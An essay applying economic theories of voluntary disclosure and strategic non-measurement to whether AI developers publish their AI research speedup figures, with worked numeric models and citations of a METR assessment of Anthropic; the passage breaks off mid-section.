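# Uncertain information endowment and strategic non-measurement of AI research speedups

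## Why silence usually counts as bad news

AI developers now use AI in their own research, and outsiders would like to know how much it speeds that research up. A developer that gives no figure may not know it, or may know it and prefer not to say.

Since about 1980, economists have studied firms that hold information but don't disclose it. Their central result is that if everyone knows a firm has the information, and the firm could prove it at no cost, outsiders will take silence to mean that the information is bad. The result weakens when outsiders are unsure whether the firm has the information, a condition known as uncertain information endowment. A firm might then even engage in strategic non-measurement, which means declining to measure something because of what having the result would lead to, not because measuring is too hard or costly.

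In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write that policymakers may need these figures to decide what developers must report and where to set regulatory thresholds, and that developers may need them to judge whether human review is keeping up with AI-generated work. Public data are limited. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the most informative records, such as internal productivity metrics and logs of code changes, belong to the laboratories.

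### Research speedup and individual uplift

The research speedup is how many times faster a developer's AI research and development goes with AI assistance than without it. A speedup of 2 means the developer does in six months what would otherwise take a year. Individual uplift is the gain in one person's speed or output on particular tasks.

The speedup in staff's own work and the speedup in model improvement can differ greatly. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, most of the METR team thought Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic staff who voted in informal polls said the best internal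 model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

These numbers are less contradictory than they look. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough reconciliation:

- A model's capabilities depend on the computing power that goes into training it and on the quality of the algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times faster for overall progress to double.
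- Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments get no extra computing power, the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling it then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
- Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so holding the new pace takes still more, maybe 10 times.

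Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calls the last figure very uncertain. But the argument seems right about the direction, since individual uplift will exceed the research speedup as long as research needs things other than researchers' time. METR's factor of two is only a stand-in for the speedup as defined above, because it compares Anthropic with its own recent past, not with the same work done without AI.

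Suppose outsiders think that a developer's speedup, s, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 1 to 3. We can write s = 1 + 2x, where x lies between 0 and 1. AI adds nothing at x = 0, doubles the speed of research at x = 1/2, and triples it at x = 1. Before the developer says anything, the outsiders' best estimate is the average, s = 2. The range is similar to METR's own uncertainty about Anthropic. By Brinsa's account, neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised the team.

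### The unraveling argument

The theory concerns verifiable disclosures, which are statements a firm can make or withhold but cannot falsify. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a diamond seller who states the stone's weight, which anyone can check on a scale. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is not verifiable, because nobody can settle what "best" means. The diamond seller can choose only how much of the truth to tell. Saying nothing counts as truthful, and so does saying that a one-ounce diamond weighs at least half an ounce. A company's internal figures can't be checked on a scale, but an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit may keep the company from falsifying them, as Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

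Suppose five firms are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own value and can prove it for free. Outsiders know the list of values but not which firm is which. They price a silent firm at the average value of the firms they think would stay silent.

| Round | Firms still silent | Price of a silent firm | Firms that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
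| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | none |

If all five firms stay silent, each is priced at 3, so the firms worth 4 and 5 disclose. Outsiders then know that any firm still silent is worth at most 3, and the price of a silent firm falls to 2. The firm worth 3, which had no reason to disclose before, now does so. The price falls again, and the firm worth 2 discloses too. The firm worth 1 gets 1 whether or not it discloses. Economists call this chain of inferences unraveling. The rounds are steps in reasoning and need not take any time. Outsiders who think this through will price a silent firm at 1 from the start, and every firm worth more will disclose at once.

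The speedup example works the same way, but with infinitely many rounds. Suppose the developer wants to look fast. If all developers stay silent, outsiders estimate x = 1/2, so any developer above 1/2 discloses. The silent ones then average 1/4, so those between 1/4 and 1/2 disclose, and so on. The estimated speedup for a silent developer falls from 2 to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and eventually to 1. No higher estimate is stable, because if outsiders estimate a silent developer's x at v, only developers below v stay silent, and these average v/2. The estimate is therefore right only when v = 0. Smith's general proof rests on the same fact, that the average of the values below v is less than v whatever the distribution.

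Vagueness does not help the firm either. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers take the label "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. Since buyers assume the worst the label allows, the seller may as well print the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, presents essentially the same argument as a formal game between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. He could always report everything, so whatever he chooses to report must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the full data would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average. If the buyer's estimate is never lower than the full data would justify and is right on average, it can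 never be higher either, so concealing data gains the salesman nothing. The proof requires the buyer to act on any relevant report, which excludes another equilibrium where the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman makes only empty ones.

### Good news for one audience, bad news for another

So far "bad" has meant low, because a developer that faces investors would like to hide a low figure. Investors will probably pay more for a company whose research is speeding up. If the developer instead faces a regulator that restricts fast progress, it would like to look slow and hide a high figure.

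The same argument works in reverse when the audience is a regulator. Developers with low speedups disclose first, and the regulator's estimate for a silent developer rises from 2 to 2.5, then 2.75, and finally 3. An investor who follows the reasoning to the end concludes that a silent developer has no speedup, while a regulator concludes that it has the largest possible speedup.

The regulator's version might also apply to a vague statement. For example, Brinsa reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Someone who believed that the company would rather look slow, and who reasoned like Grossman's apple buyer, would have taken this to mean just under 2. In the private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly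 be higher.

In practice the audiences overlap. Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the earlier pace. Regulators can read that filing too. In *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Philip Bond and Yao Zeng examine a firm that does not know which kind of audience it has. This doubt does not stop unraveling by itself, because the firms that expect to gain most from disclosure still go first. But if firms also dislike risk, those with extreme values stay silent and only those with middling values disclose. In the speedup example, a developer near 1 or near 3 would keep quiet, because its figure would please one audience and alarm the other.

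Most of the theory avoids this complication. Verrecchia (2001) observes in *Essays on Disclosure* that research on firms' discretion to disclose typically treats the market as a single representative consumer of information. Taking one audience at a time is also the clearest way to think about speedups, provided one names the audience.

### What the argument assumes

Full unraveling needs four conditions:

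1. Outsiders know that the firm has the information.
2. Disclosure is free and truthful.
3. All outsiders want the same thing.
4. Outsiders draw the right inference from silence.

Few real settings meet all of them. For example, a developer that wants to look fast may lose an amount c by publishing its figure. It will then publish only when the figure exceeds the estimate outsiders would make from its silence by at least c. The cutoff T solves T − c = T/2, so T = 2c. With c = 0.1, every developer with x below 0.2 (a speedup below 1.4) stays silent, and outsiders who understand this estimate a silent developer's speedup at 1.2.

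The cost that matters most to AI developers may be the proprietary cost, the loss a firm suffers when a disclosure helps its rivals. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation is reasonable, and if it is true, outsiders should not take the gaps as a sign of bad news, but a company hiding something embarrassing would say the same. Nobody doubts that Anthropic had the evidence, though, and Smith suggests that when a firm is known to have evidence, costs are the more likely explanation for its silence.

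To draw the right inference from silence, an audience must think through the motives of the silent firm and of every other firm that could have spoken and did not. It must also be able to act on small changes in its beliefs, a requirement that *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) singles out. Suppose a regulator can only restrict a developer or leave it alone, and restricts it if it estimates a speedup above 2.2. If all developers keep quiet, the estimate stays at 2 and the regulator does nothing. A developer with a speedup of 1 could prove that it is slow, but it would gain nothing because it is already unrestricted. Without disclosures from slow developers, the regulator has no reason to raise its estimate for the silent ones, and a developer with a speedup of 3 stays hidden among them. Many rules work by thresholds, so this exception could matter quite a lot.

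Uncertain information endowment relaxes the condition that outsiders know the firm is informed. Grossman assumes this condition openly, stating that the buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Milgrom concedes that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests making the amount of data random and impossible to verify, but does not explore that case. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye took up the problem in 1985. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises Dye's model as one in which outsiders cannot distinguish a firm that is withholding information from one that has none.

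The condition is harmless for apples, because the seller packed the box. But a research speedup is hard to measure, and a developer has no figure until somebody decides to estimate one. Brinsa reports that after METR's assessment appeared, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". A developer could write the same sentence whether it had never tried to measure its speedup or had a good estimate and wanted to keep it private.

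## How uncertainty about what a firm knows lets it stay silent

If outsiders cannot tell whether a firm knows its own figure, they will still treat its silence as a bad sign, but only to a limited extent. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers this as one of two theories of why managers withhold information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) completed the theory by deriving an equation for the threshold at which a firm switches from silence to disclosure and working out what moves that threshold.

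Dye calls information proprietary if disclosing it could change the firm's future earnings. He studies nonproprietary information, such as a forecast of annual earnings, whose disclosure would change the share price but not the earnings. A speedup figure alone may be nearly nonproprietary, since a rival learns much less from the number 1.7 than from the evidence behind it.

### The set-up

The model runs in four steps:

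1. Outsiders know which values x could take and how likely each one is. The average is μ.
2. The firm learns x with probability p and learns nothing with probability 1 − p. This chance does not depend on x.
3. A firm that has learned x either discloses it truthfully or stays silent. A firm that has learned nothing must stay silent, and it cannot prove that it knows nothing.
4. Outsiders value the firm at their best estimate of x, given what they have heard.

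Outsiders know p, but not whether this particular firm is informed. The firm wants the valuation in step 4 to be as high as possible. Dye assumes that current shareholders prefer whatever policy maximises the share price at that moment, and that the firm follows it (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012, *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*).

Smith cites estimates by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who found that models of this kind cannot explain how often managers forecast bad news. Real managers may also want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if they withhold bad news. Where these motives are strong, the model will overstate how much a firm hides.

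Smith also points out that "uninformed" managers can include those who have information but no credible way to convey it. They will be silent too, so the same equation applies to them. This matters for research speedups because a developer may have only its staff's impressions to go on. Here p is best understood as the probability that the developer has a figure it could back up, which may be well below the probability that somebody there has a good guess.

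### Deriving the threshold

Outsiders value a firm that discloses at x. They cannot see a silent firm's x, so they value all silent firms the same. An informed firm therefore discloses when x is above that value and stays silent when x is below it. At the disclosure threshold x*, the firm is indifferent, so x* must equal the outsiders' estimate for a silent firm.

To find this estimate, we average over everyone who is silent. Uninformed firms make up a share 1 − p of all firms, and their average value is μ. Informed firms that hide their figure make up a share pF(x*), where F(x*) is the probability that x is at or below the threshold. Their average value is E(x | x ≤ x*), the mean of the values below the threshold. So

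x* = [(1 − p)μ + pF(x*)E(x | x ≤ x*)] / [(1 − p) + pF(x*)]

The denominator is the share of all firms that stay silent, and the numerator adds up their values. If p = 1, there are no uninformed firms and the equation reduces to x* = E(x | x ≤ x*), which holds only at the lowest possible value, a result called unraveling. If p is below 1, the uninformed firms raise the average value of silent firms, and firms with bad news can stay silent without being distinguished from them. Jiang (2025) calls this the "benefit of doubt" in the lecture slides *Module 4*.

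Multiplying out and collecting terms gives (1 − p)(μ − x*) = pF(x*)[x* − E(x | x ≤ x*)]. Integration by parts turns the right-hand side into the form that Jung and Kwon use:

(1 − p)(μ − x*) = p ∫ F(x) dx, with the integral running from the lowest possible value up to x*

An uninformed firm is worth μ on average but outsiders value it at x*, so the left-hand side measures how much they underestimate uninformed firms in total. The right-hand side measures how much they overestimate the firms that hide what they know. The two errors cancel, so outsiders value silent firms correctly on average, though they are wrong about nearly every one. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski compare the integral to the value of a put option, a contract that lets its owner sell something at a fixed price. A firm worth less than x* can in effect sell itself for x* by staying silent.

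This form also shows that there is exactly one threshold. As x* rises from the lowest possible value to μ, the left-hand side falls steadily to zero while the right-hand side rises from zero, so they meet once, below μ. There are therefore always some informed firms that hide their news, and all of them have below-average news.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) unifies this model and the disclosure-cost model. One can think of an uninformed firm as facing an infinite disclosure cost, since it cannot disclose. Unraveling fails only if some firms would do worse by disclosing, after paying the cost, than by letting outsiders take them for the worst firm.

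### How much a developer can hide

In the speedup example, s = 1 + 2x and every x between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Then F(x) = x, μ = 1/2, and the firms below the threshold average x*/2. The equation becomes (1 − p)(1/2 − x*) = p(x*)²/2, and its solution is

x* = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

The table gives the results for a developer that wants to look fast, and its last column gives them for one that wants to look slow.

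| p | Threshold x* | Hides speedups below | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a figure | If it wants to look slow, hides speedups above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.83 | 71% | 29% | 2.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 32% | 68% | 2.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 10% | 90% | 2.82 |

When p = 0.5, unraveling still starts but soon stops. If nobody discloses, outsiders estimate 2, so informed developers above 2 disclose. The estimate for the rest then falls to 1.833, so informed developers between 1.833 and 2 disclose as well. After that, the estimate falls only to 1.828 and stays there, because the uninformed half of developers cannot leave the silent group. When outsiders were sure that the developer had a figure, the estimate fell all the way to 1.

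Suspicion that a developer has a speedup figure does fairly little to stop the developer from hiding it. If p is the probability outsiders assign to the developer having a figure, the share of developers that stay silent is √(1 − p), so the share halves only when outsiders' doubt, 1 − p, falls to a quarter of its earlier level. Even if outsiders are 99% sure that the developer has a figure, a developer that knows its speedup is 1.1 still does better by saying nothing.

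Outsiders underestimate developers that really don't know their speedup, because some silent developers are hiding low figures. With p = 0.5, outsiders estimate a silent developer's speedup at 1.83, although the uninformed ones average 2. Half of all developers are uninformed, and outsiders underestimate their speedups by 0.17 on average. Another 21% are hiding a figure, and outsiders overestimate their speedups by 0.41 on average. Multiplying each group's share by its average error gives 0.086 in both cases, as the Jung–Kwon equation requires.

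Outsiders are nevertheless as pessimistic as they can reasonably be. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, prove that x* is the lowest estimate outsiders could reach under any rule about which figures firms hide. With p = 0.5 again, the estimate for a silent developer would be 1.87 if developers hid only speedups below 1.4, and 1.85 if they hid everything below 2.2. The equilibrium estimate of 1.83 is lower than both, because adding a developer above the silent group's average raises that average, and so does removing one below it.

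Dye takes p as known and does not explain how outsiders come to know it. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski observe that one can instead solve the equation for p, using the valuation of a silent firm. For example, if outsiders put a silent developer's speedup at 1.6, they must think there is about an 82% chance that it has a figure. This could be a useful check on people who say they read nothing into a developer's silence but lower their estimate anyway.

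### When high figures are the bad news

If the developer wants to look slow to a regulator, the threshold lies as far above 2 as it lay below 2 for investors. The developer hides any figure above 2.17 when p = 0.5, but only figures above 2.82 when p = 0.99. A regulator that is nearly sure the developer has measured can therefore be nearly sure of hearing all but the highest figures.

In *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter study managers who may or may not know the variance of their firm's future cash flows, a measure of risk that investors dislike. Informed managers disclose low variances and withhold high ones. If every informed manager disclosed, investors would assume a silent firm was uninformed and had average variance, so a manager with a high variance would stay silent. If no informed manager disclosed,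 one with a low variance would gain by disclosing.

If p = 0.5, the figures a developer would publish whichever of the two audiences it faced alone lie between 1.83 and 2.17. This range is narrow because outsiders are so unsure whether the developer has measured at all. At p = 0.9, it widens to between 1.48 and 2.52.

### What moves the threshold

A higher p always leads to more disclosure from informed firms. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) calls the effect unambiguous because, for any threshold, a higher chance that the sender is informed makes silence more likely to reflect concealment. Jiang applies this to companies about to announce their earnings. As the date approaches, it becomes harder to believe that managers don't yet know the result, so managers become more willing to disclose bad news.

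Smith thinks the model suits drug companies awaiting clinical trials, whose results arrive at times that outsiders can't predict. It suits earnings forecasts less well, because a firm almost certainly has some worthwhile information about its own earnings. Research speedups seem to fall in between. A developer can easily lack a careful estimate, but its researchers use AI tools every day and almost certainly have some idea of the speedup.

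If outsiders come to expect better values, the threshold rises, but this need not change how often firms disclose. Smith proves that if values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of disclosure depends on neither the mean nor the spread. In the speedup example, if speedups could lie anywhere from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 3, then with p = 0.5 the threshold would rise from 1.83 to 2.66, but informed developers would still hide 41% of the time. As AI improves, developers may therefore start to hide a speedup of 2 that they would once have published, without disclosing less often overall.

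#### Bad news from outside

Outside news can lead a firm to publish a figure it was withholding. Suppose p = 0.5 and a developer with a speedup of 1.7 stays silent because outsiders estimate a silent developer's speedup at 1.83. Then an independent study convinces everyone that speedups lie between 1 and 2. The estimate for a silent developer drops to 1.41, so the developer now gains by publishing its 1.7.

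The disclosure shows that things are not as bad as outsiders feared, but it also suggests that the developer had the figure all along. Jung and Kwon likewise infer that managers who disclose after bad news had been withholding information. Outsiders can be sure that the developer was withholding only if they can tell that the figure is older than the study. A developer that could plausibly have measured its speedup in response to the study can still claim that it had no figure to disclose earlier.

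It would be natural to conclude that firms disclose more often after bad news, but Acharya and colleagues show that this depends on the order of events. If the study comes out before any developer has had the chance to speak, the threshold falls to 1.41, but the developers' own figures are probably lower too. Informed developers still hide 41% of the time, and the two effects cancel exactly. If developers could have spoken earlier, those above 1.83 have already done so, and the study brings out those between 1.41 and 1.83. Good news has no such effect. If the study had put speedups between 2 and 3, every informed developer in that range would already have published. (A developer that expects a study has a further reason to wait for it, which models with several periods take into account.)

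For a developer that faces a regulator, bad news would be evidence that speedups are high. If the regulator learned that speedups lie between 2 and 3, its estimate for a silent developer would rise from 2.17 to 2.59, and a developer that had been hiding a speedup of 2.4 would want to publish it.

All this assumes that outsiders can trust the news. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024), in *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, consider news that may be genuine or made up, such as a rumour on social media. In their main model, news can be genuine only if the firm has the information, and the firm must decide before the news arrives whether to disclose. A leaked speedup figure would fit this description quite well.

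Under these conditions, no single threshold for publishing can work. Suppose developers published every speedup above 1.5. A leak that puts a silent developer at 1.6 must be false, because a developer with that figure would have published it. Genuine leaks come only from informed developers, so a false leak makes it more likely that the developer knows nothing, which raises outsiders' estimate of its speedup. A leak of 1.4, however, might well be true. A developer just above 1.5 would therefore do distinctly better by staying silent than one just below, and would no longer want to publish.

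Frenkel and colleagues find that firms hide low values and disclose high ones. For values in between, firms choose at random, and are more likely to disclose higher values. Even the lower end of this middle range is above the threshold in Dye's model, so the prospect of rumours makes firms disclose less. Outsiders do not necessarily know less as a result, because the rumours also carry some information.

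### If a firm could prove its ignorance

The most fragile assumption may be that an uninformed firm cannot prove it is uninformed. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that in several models where unraveling fails, outsiders are unsure how much evidence the sender has, and the sender cannot prove that it lacks evidence. Dye (2017) similarly argues in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* that buyers should not assume the worst of a silent seller if it may have nothing to report and no way to convince them of that.

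If uninformed developers could prove their ignorance for free, they would. Outsiders would then estimate their speedup at 2, the average for uninformed developers. If they stay silent instead, investors estimate 1.83, which is worse for developers who want to look fast, and a regulator estimates 2.17, which is worse for developers who want to look slow. Once all the uninformed developers had proved their ignorance, outsiders would know that anyone still silent was hiding a figure, and unraveling would be complete.

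Proof lowers the threshold considerably even when some uninformed developers can't provide it. Suppose p = 0.5, and nine out of ten uninformed developers can show that they know nothing. The silent group then contains a tenth as many uninformed developers, and the threshold falls from 1.83 to 1.46. The threshold would be about the same if no one could offer such proof but outsiders had been 91% sure from the start that the developer was informed.

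A single document can show that a developer has an estimate of its AI research speedup, but it is hard to prove that a developer has none. It is also unclear what should count as an estimate. A staff survey, a manager's guess and a dashboard of code changes each provide some information about the speedup, but a developer with all three could honestly claim never to have measured it.

The appeal of pretending to be ignorant also depends on how uninformed firms compare with informed ones. Dye, and Jung and Kwon, assume that uninformed firms are no better or worse, but Acharya and colleagues allow them to differ. They could differ here, since a developer that gets little from AI may not bother to measure the effect. Suppose that informed developers' speedups are spread evenly from 1 to 3, as before, but uninformed developers' speedups average only 1.3, with p = 0.5. A developer that wants to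 impress investors would then hide only speedups below 1.28. One that wants to reassure a regulator would hide everything above 1.71, because silence would now suggest a small speedup. Under this assumption, silence works much better for hiding speedups from regulators than from investors.

### More than one figure

If a firm can have at most one figure, disclosing it leaves nothing to hide. *Selective disclosures in the presence of uncertainty about information endowment* (Pae, 2005) extends the model to a firm that may have up to two pieces of information and can release either, both or neither. When such a firm publishes one figure, outsiders still don't know whether it is withholding another.

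Suppose that a developer's research has two unrelated parts, and that its overall speedup is the average of the two parts' speedups. The developer has an independent 50% chance of knowing each part's speedup. It publishes a figure of 2.6 for one part and is silent about the other. Outsiders put the missing figure at 1.83, so they estimate an overall speedup of 2.21. If they were certain that the developer knew both figures, they would put the missing one at 1 and the overall speedup at 1.8.

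Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) argue in *Not Only What but also When* that outsiders who see one published figure cannot tell for sure whether the firm has another. If only firms with two figures ever released just one, doing so would reveal that the firm was hiding the other, and by the usual unraveling argument it would have to release both. If instead only firms with one figure did so, outsiders would stop suspecting a second, and every firm with a bad second figure would hide it. In equilibrium, therefore, the firms that release a single figure must include both some that have only one and some that have two.

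A figure for individual uplift published alone is therefore rather weak evidence. The developer may have published it because it was the only measurement they had, or because it looked better than the research speedup. Guttman and colleagues also describe Shin's work on firms whose projects each either succeed or fail. In Shin's "sanitization" strategy, a firm reports its successes and omits its failures. Outsiders who know how many projects there were can allow for the missing failures, but to do the same for speedups they would need to know how many measurements the developer had made.

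### Better and worse measurements

So far we have assumed that an informed firm knows x exactly. Nobody will know a research speedup exactly, but Gietzmann and Ostaszewski show that the model also works with noisy information. We replace x with the estimate that outsiders would form if they heard the noisy figure. The only condition is that a higher figure must lead to a higher estimate.

Suppose a developer's method gives the true speedup half the time, and otherwise gives a random number between 1 and 3. Outsiders who hear a figure then move their estimate only halfway from 2 towards it, so estimates range from 1.5 to 2.5. With p = 0.5, the estimate for a silent developer is 1.91, and the developer hides any measured figure below 1.83, as before. Noise makes silence less damaging but does not by itself change how often developers are silent.

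Quality can still affect disclosure through p, the probability of obtaining information, because better methods may be less likely to produce an answer. Penno examines a broad family of assumptions about how p varies with the quality of the information. Under every one of them, disclosure becomes less frequent over some range as quality, judged in advance, rises. Under some of them, this holds over the whole range.

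For example, a staff survey might give a developer a usable figure 90% of the time, and a controlled experiment only 50% of the time. If outsiders know which method the developer uses, it will publish a figure in 68% of cases with the survey and 29% with the experiment. The experiment could easily be more informative on average, but a regulator that judged openness by the number of published figures would prefer the survey. A developer that picks its own method also has some control over p, the probability that it gets a usable figure.

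## When a firm can choose whether to measure

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a firm has information, but a developer can choose whether to estimate its research speedup. If measuring is free and covert, meaning that outsiders can't see whether it took place, the model gives even a developer that fears bad news no reason to avoid measuring, because it can publish a good figure and withhold a bad one. Dye's model explains why firms withhold information they have, but a decision not to measure needs another explanation.

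### The gain from measuring in secret

Take a developer that wants to look fast, with x again equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and a speedup of 1 + 2x. Outsiders estimate a silent developer's x at x*, and a developer that has not measured must accept this estimate. A developer that has measured finds with probability 1 − x* that its figure is above x*. It then publishes the figure and gains (1 − x*)/2 on average. Otherwise it stays silent and gets x*, as it would have without measuring. So the expected gain from secret measurement is

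(1 − x*) × (1 − x*)/2 = (1 − x*)²/2

The gain depends on how many developers outsiders expect to have measured, because x* falls as this share rises.

| Share of developers that outsiders expect to have measured | Estimated speedup of a silent developer | Gain from measuring in secret, in units of x | The same gain in units of speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1.83 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
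| 90% | 1.48 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

A developer that wants to look slow gains the same amounts, since it can publish low figures and hide high ones. Fear of what a regulator will think is therefore no better an explanation for not measuring than fear of what investors will think.

If measuring is free, every developer gains from it whatever outsiders believe. Outsiders can work this out, so they assume that a silent developer is hiding a figure, and unraveling is again complete. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) reaches the same limit for sellers who can test an asset before selling it. If tests always give a result and their cost falls towards zero, nearly every seller tests, and the price of an asset without a published result falls to the lowest possible value. Silence remains ambiguous only if measurement sometimes fails or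 some firms find it too expensive.

### Two equilibria

Suppose measuring costs a developer 0.2, in units of x. If outsiders think nobody measures, a developer gains only 0.125 by measuring, so nobody does. If they think everybody measures, the gain is 0.5, so everybody does. Both beliefs are self-fulfilling at any cost between 0.125 and 0.5. Everybody measures if the cost is below 0.125, and nobody does if it is above 0.5.

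There is also a balance point at which outsiders expect 66% of developers to measure and the gain from measuring equals its cost of 0.2. It is unstable because if outsiders came to expect 70%, measuring would be worth more than it cost, and the remaining developers would want to measure too.

DeMarzo and colleagues note that equilibria with and without testing can coexist in their model. *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design* (Pavan and Tirole, 2023) uses the term "expectation conformity" for contracting parties' tendency to gather information as intensively as others expect them to. Something similar could happen among AI developers. If several began to publish speedups, outsiders would more readily assume that the rest had figures too, which would give the rest more reason to get them.

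Developers as a group are better off if nobody measures. Outsiders are right on average in both equilibria, so their average estimate of x is 1/2 either way, and the slow developers lose whatever reputation the fast ones gain when everybody measures. But measuring also lowers each developer's payoff by 0.2. Outsiders learn every developer's speedup if everybody measures and nothing if nobody does.

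Unreliable methods make measurement less attractive. If a method gives a usable figure only half the time, the gain from measuring is 0.0625 when outsiders expect nobody to try it and 0.086 when they expect everybody to. Nobody will therefore measure if the cost is above 0.086. The developer would then be declining to pay for a poor method, which is different from strategic non-measurement.

Costs may also differ between firms, so that some measure and others don't. DeMarzo and colleagues give an example with an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, a noisy test, and testing costs that average 0.2 but vary widely. The 47% of sellers with the lowest costs take the test and receive an average price of 0.57. Sellers who disclose nothing receive 0.44, although untested assets are worth 0.5 on average. Similarly, a developer that already logs its researchers' work in detail might gain,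 while one that would have to set up an experiment loses.

### When outsiders can see the choice

Measurement is overt if outsiders can see whether it took place. They then estimate x at 1/2 for a developer that has not measured. For a developer that has measured, their estimate depends on what it publishes but still averages 1/2, so the developer pays for the measurement without improving its average reputation. With a cost of 0.1, every developer would measure in secret and none would measure in the open.

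Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, prove a similar result for a sender that chooses how much evidence to gather and pays more for finer evidence. When the audience can see how much evidence the sender chooses to gather, the sender gathers none. When the audience can't see this choice, the sender would like to commit to gathering none, but gathers some anyway if evidence is cheap enough. The audience therefore never does worse when the choice is hidden, and sometimes does better. A rule that made developers announce whether they had measured their speedup, but let them withhold the result, could therefore lead to fewer measurements.

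In Whitmeyer and Zhang's main model, the sender pays a fee to certify its evidence, and may also certify that it has gathered none. If certification is free, the sender gathers nothing, even when acquisition is covert. If the audience expected it to look for evidence, silence would reveal a bad result, so the sender would get the average valuation less the cost of looking. It could get the full average by not looking and proving it. A fee makes this proof less attractive than looking, because a sender that looks pays the fee only when the news is good. In their example with x spread evenly from 0 to 1, if learning x exactly costs 0.033, the sender gathers evidence only when the fee is between 0.1 and 0.4. They report that their main findings also hold in Dye's setting, where acquisition sometimes fails and disclosure is free.

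Whether a firm prefers to measure openly depends on how its payoff varies with its reputation. If each rise in the estimate is worth the same to the firm as the last, or less, the firm prefers not to measure openly. This can change when the firm has to persuade an audience. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin 2023) studies a sender that wants a receiver to accept a project, such as a drug company seeking approval. The receiver accepts only if the project's expected quality exceeds a standard that the sender does not know, and the standard is most likely to be higher than the quality the receiver initially expects. In this case the sender looks for evidence, whether or not the receiver can see it doing so. If it could choose how reliably its tests produced a result, it would choose tests that always produced one.

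A regulator gives developers a reason to measure their speedups if it restricts them by default. Suppose it assumes a speedup of 2 without evidence and restricts any developer whose estimated speedup is above 1.8. Every developer is then restricted unless it presents evidence, and one that measures has a 40% chance of finding a speedup of 1.8 or less and avoiding the restriction. If the limit is 2.2 instead, developers are unrestricted without evidence and gain nothing by measuring.

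Developers can benefit from overt non-measurement only if outsiders can tell that no measurement took place. A company-wide survey is hard to keep secret, but an analyst may be able to compare a few internal logs without any outsider finding out. Asking the developer directly helps only if it has to answer honestly. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that if a house seller had to answer truthfully when asked "Did you investigate and get bad news?", voluntary disclosure would in effect become mandatory. A right to keep bad news private therefore has to include a right to mislead people who ask about it. Where developers have such a right, the statement "we have not measured this" is weak evidence that no measurement took place.

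A firm may also choose how likely it is to become informed. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski extend Dye's model to let managers choose this probability, which outsiders can work out from what they know about the firm. A higher probability hurts a silent firm that has no news and reduces the benefit of hiding bad news. If managers cared only about the average valuation, they would be indifferent. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski instead assume that managers weigh the two effects as separate kinds of risk, and find that those with the least precise forecasts disclose most often, to offset part of the discount that investors apply to uncertain firms. The result suggests that a developer with poor methods need not disclose the least, though it relies on rather specific assumptions about what managers want.

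### A duty to disclose known results

If a law requires firms only to disclose what they know, a firm can lawfully stay silent by not measuring. Some laws require measurement as well. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) mentions the American rule that car makers must measure fuel economy and report it.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, examined this problem for sellers who can test their products for free. The speedup example shows how a duty can backfire:

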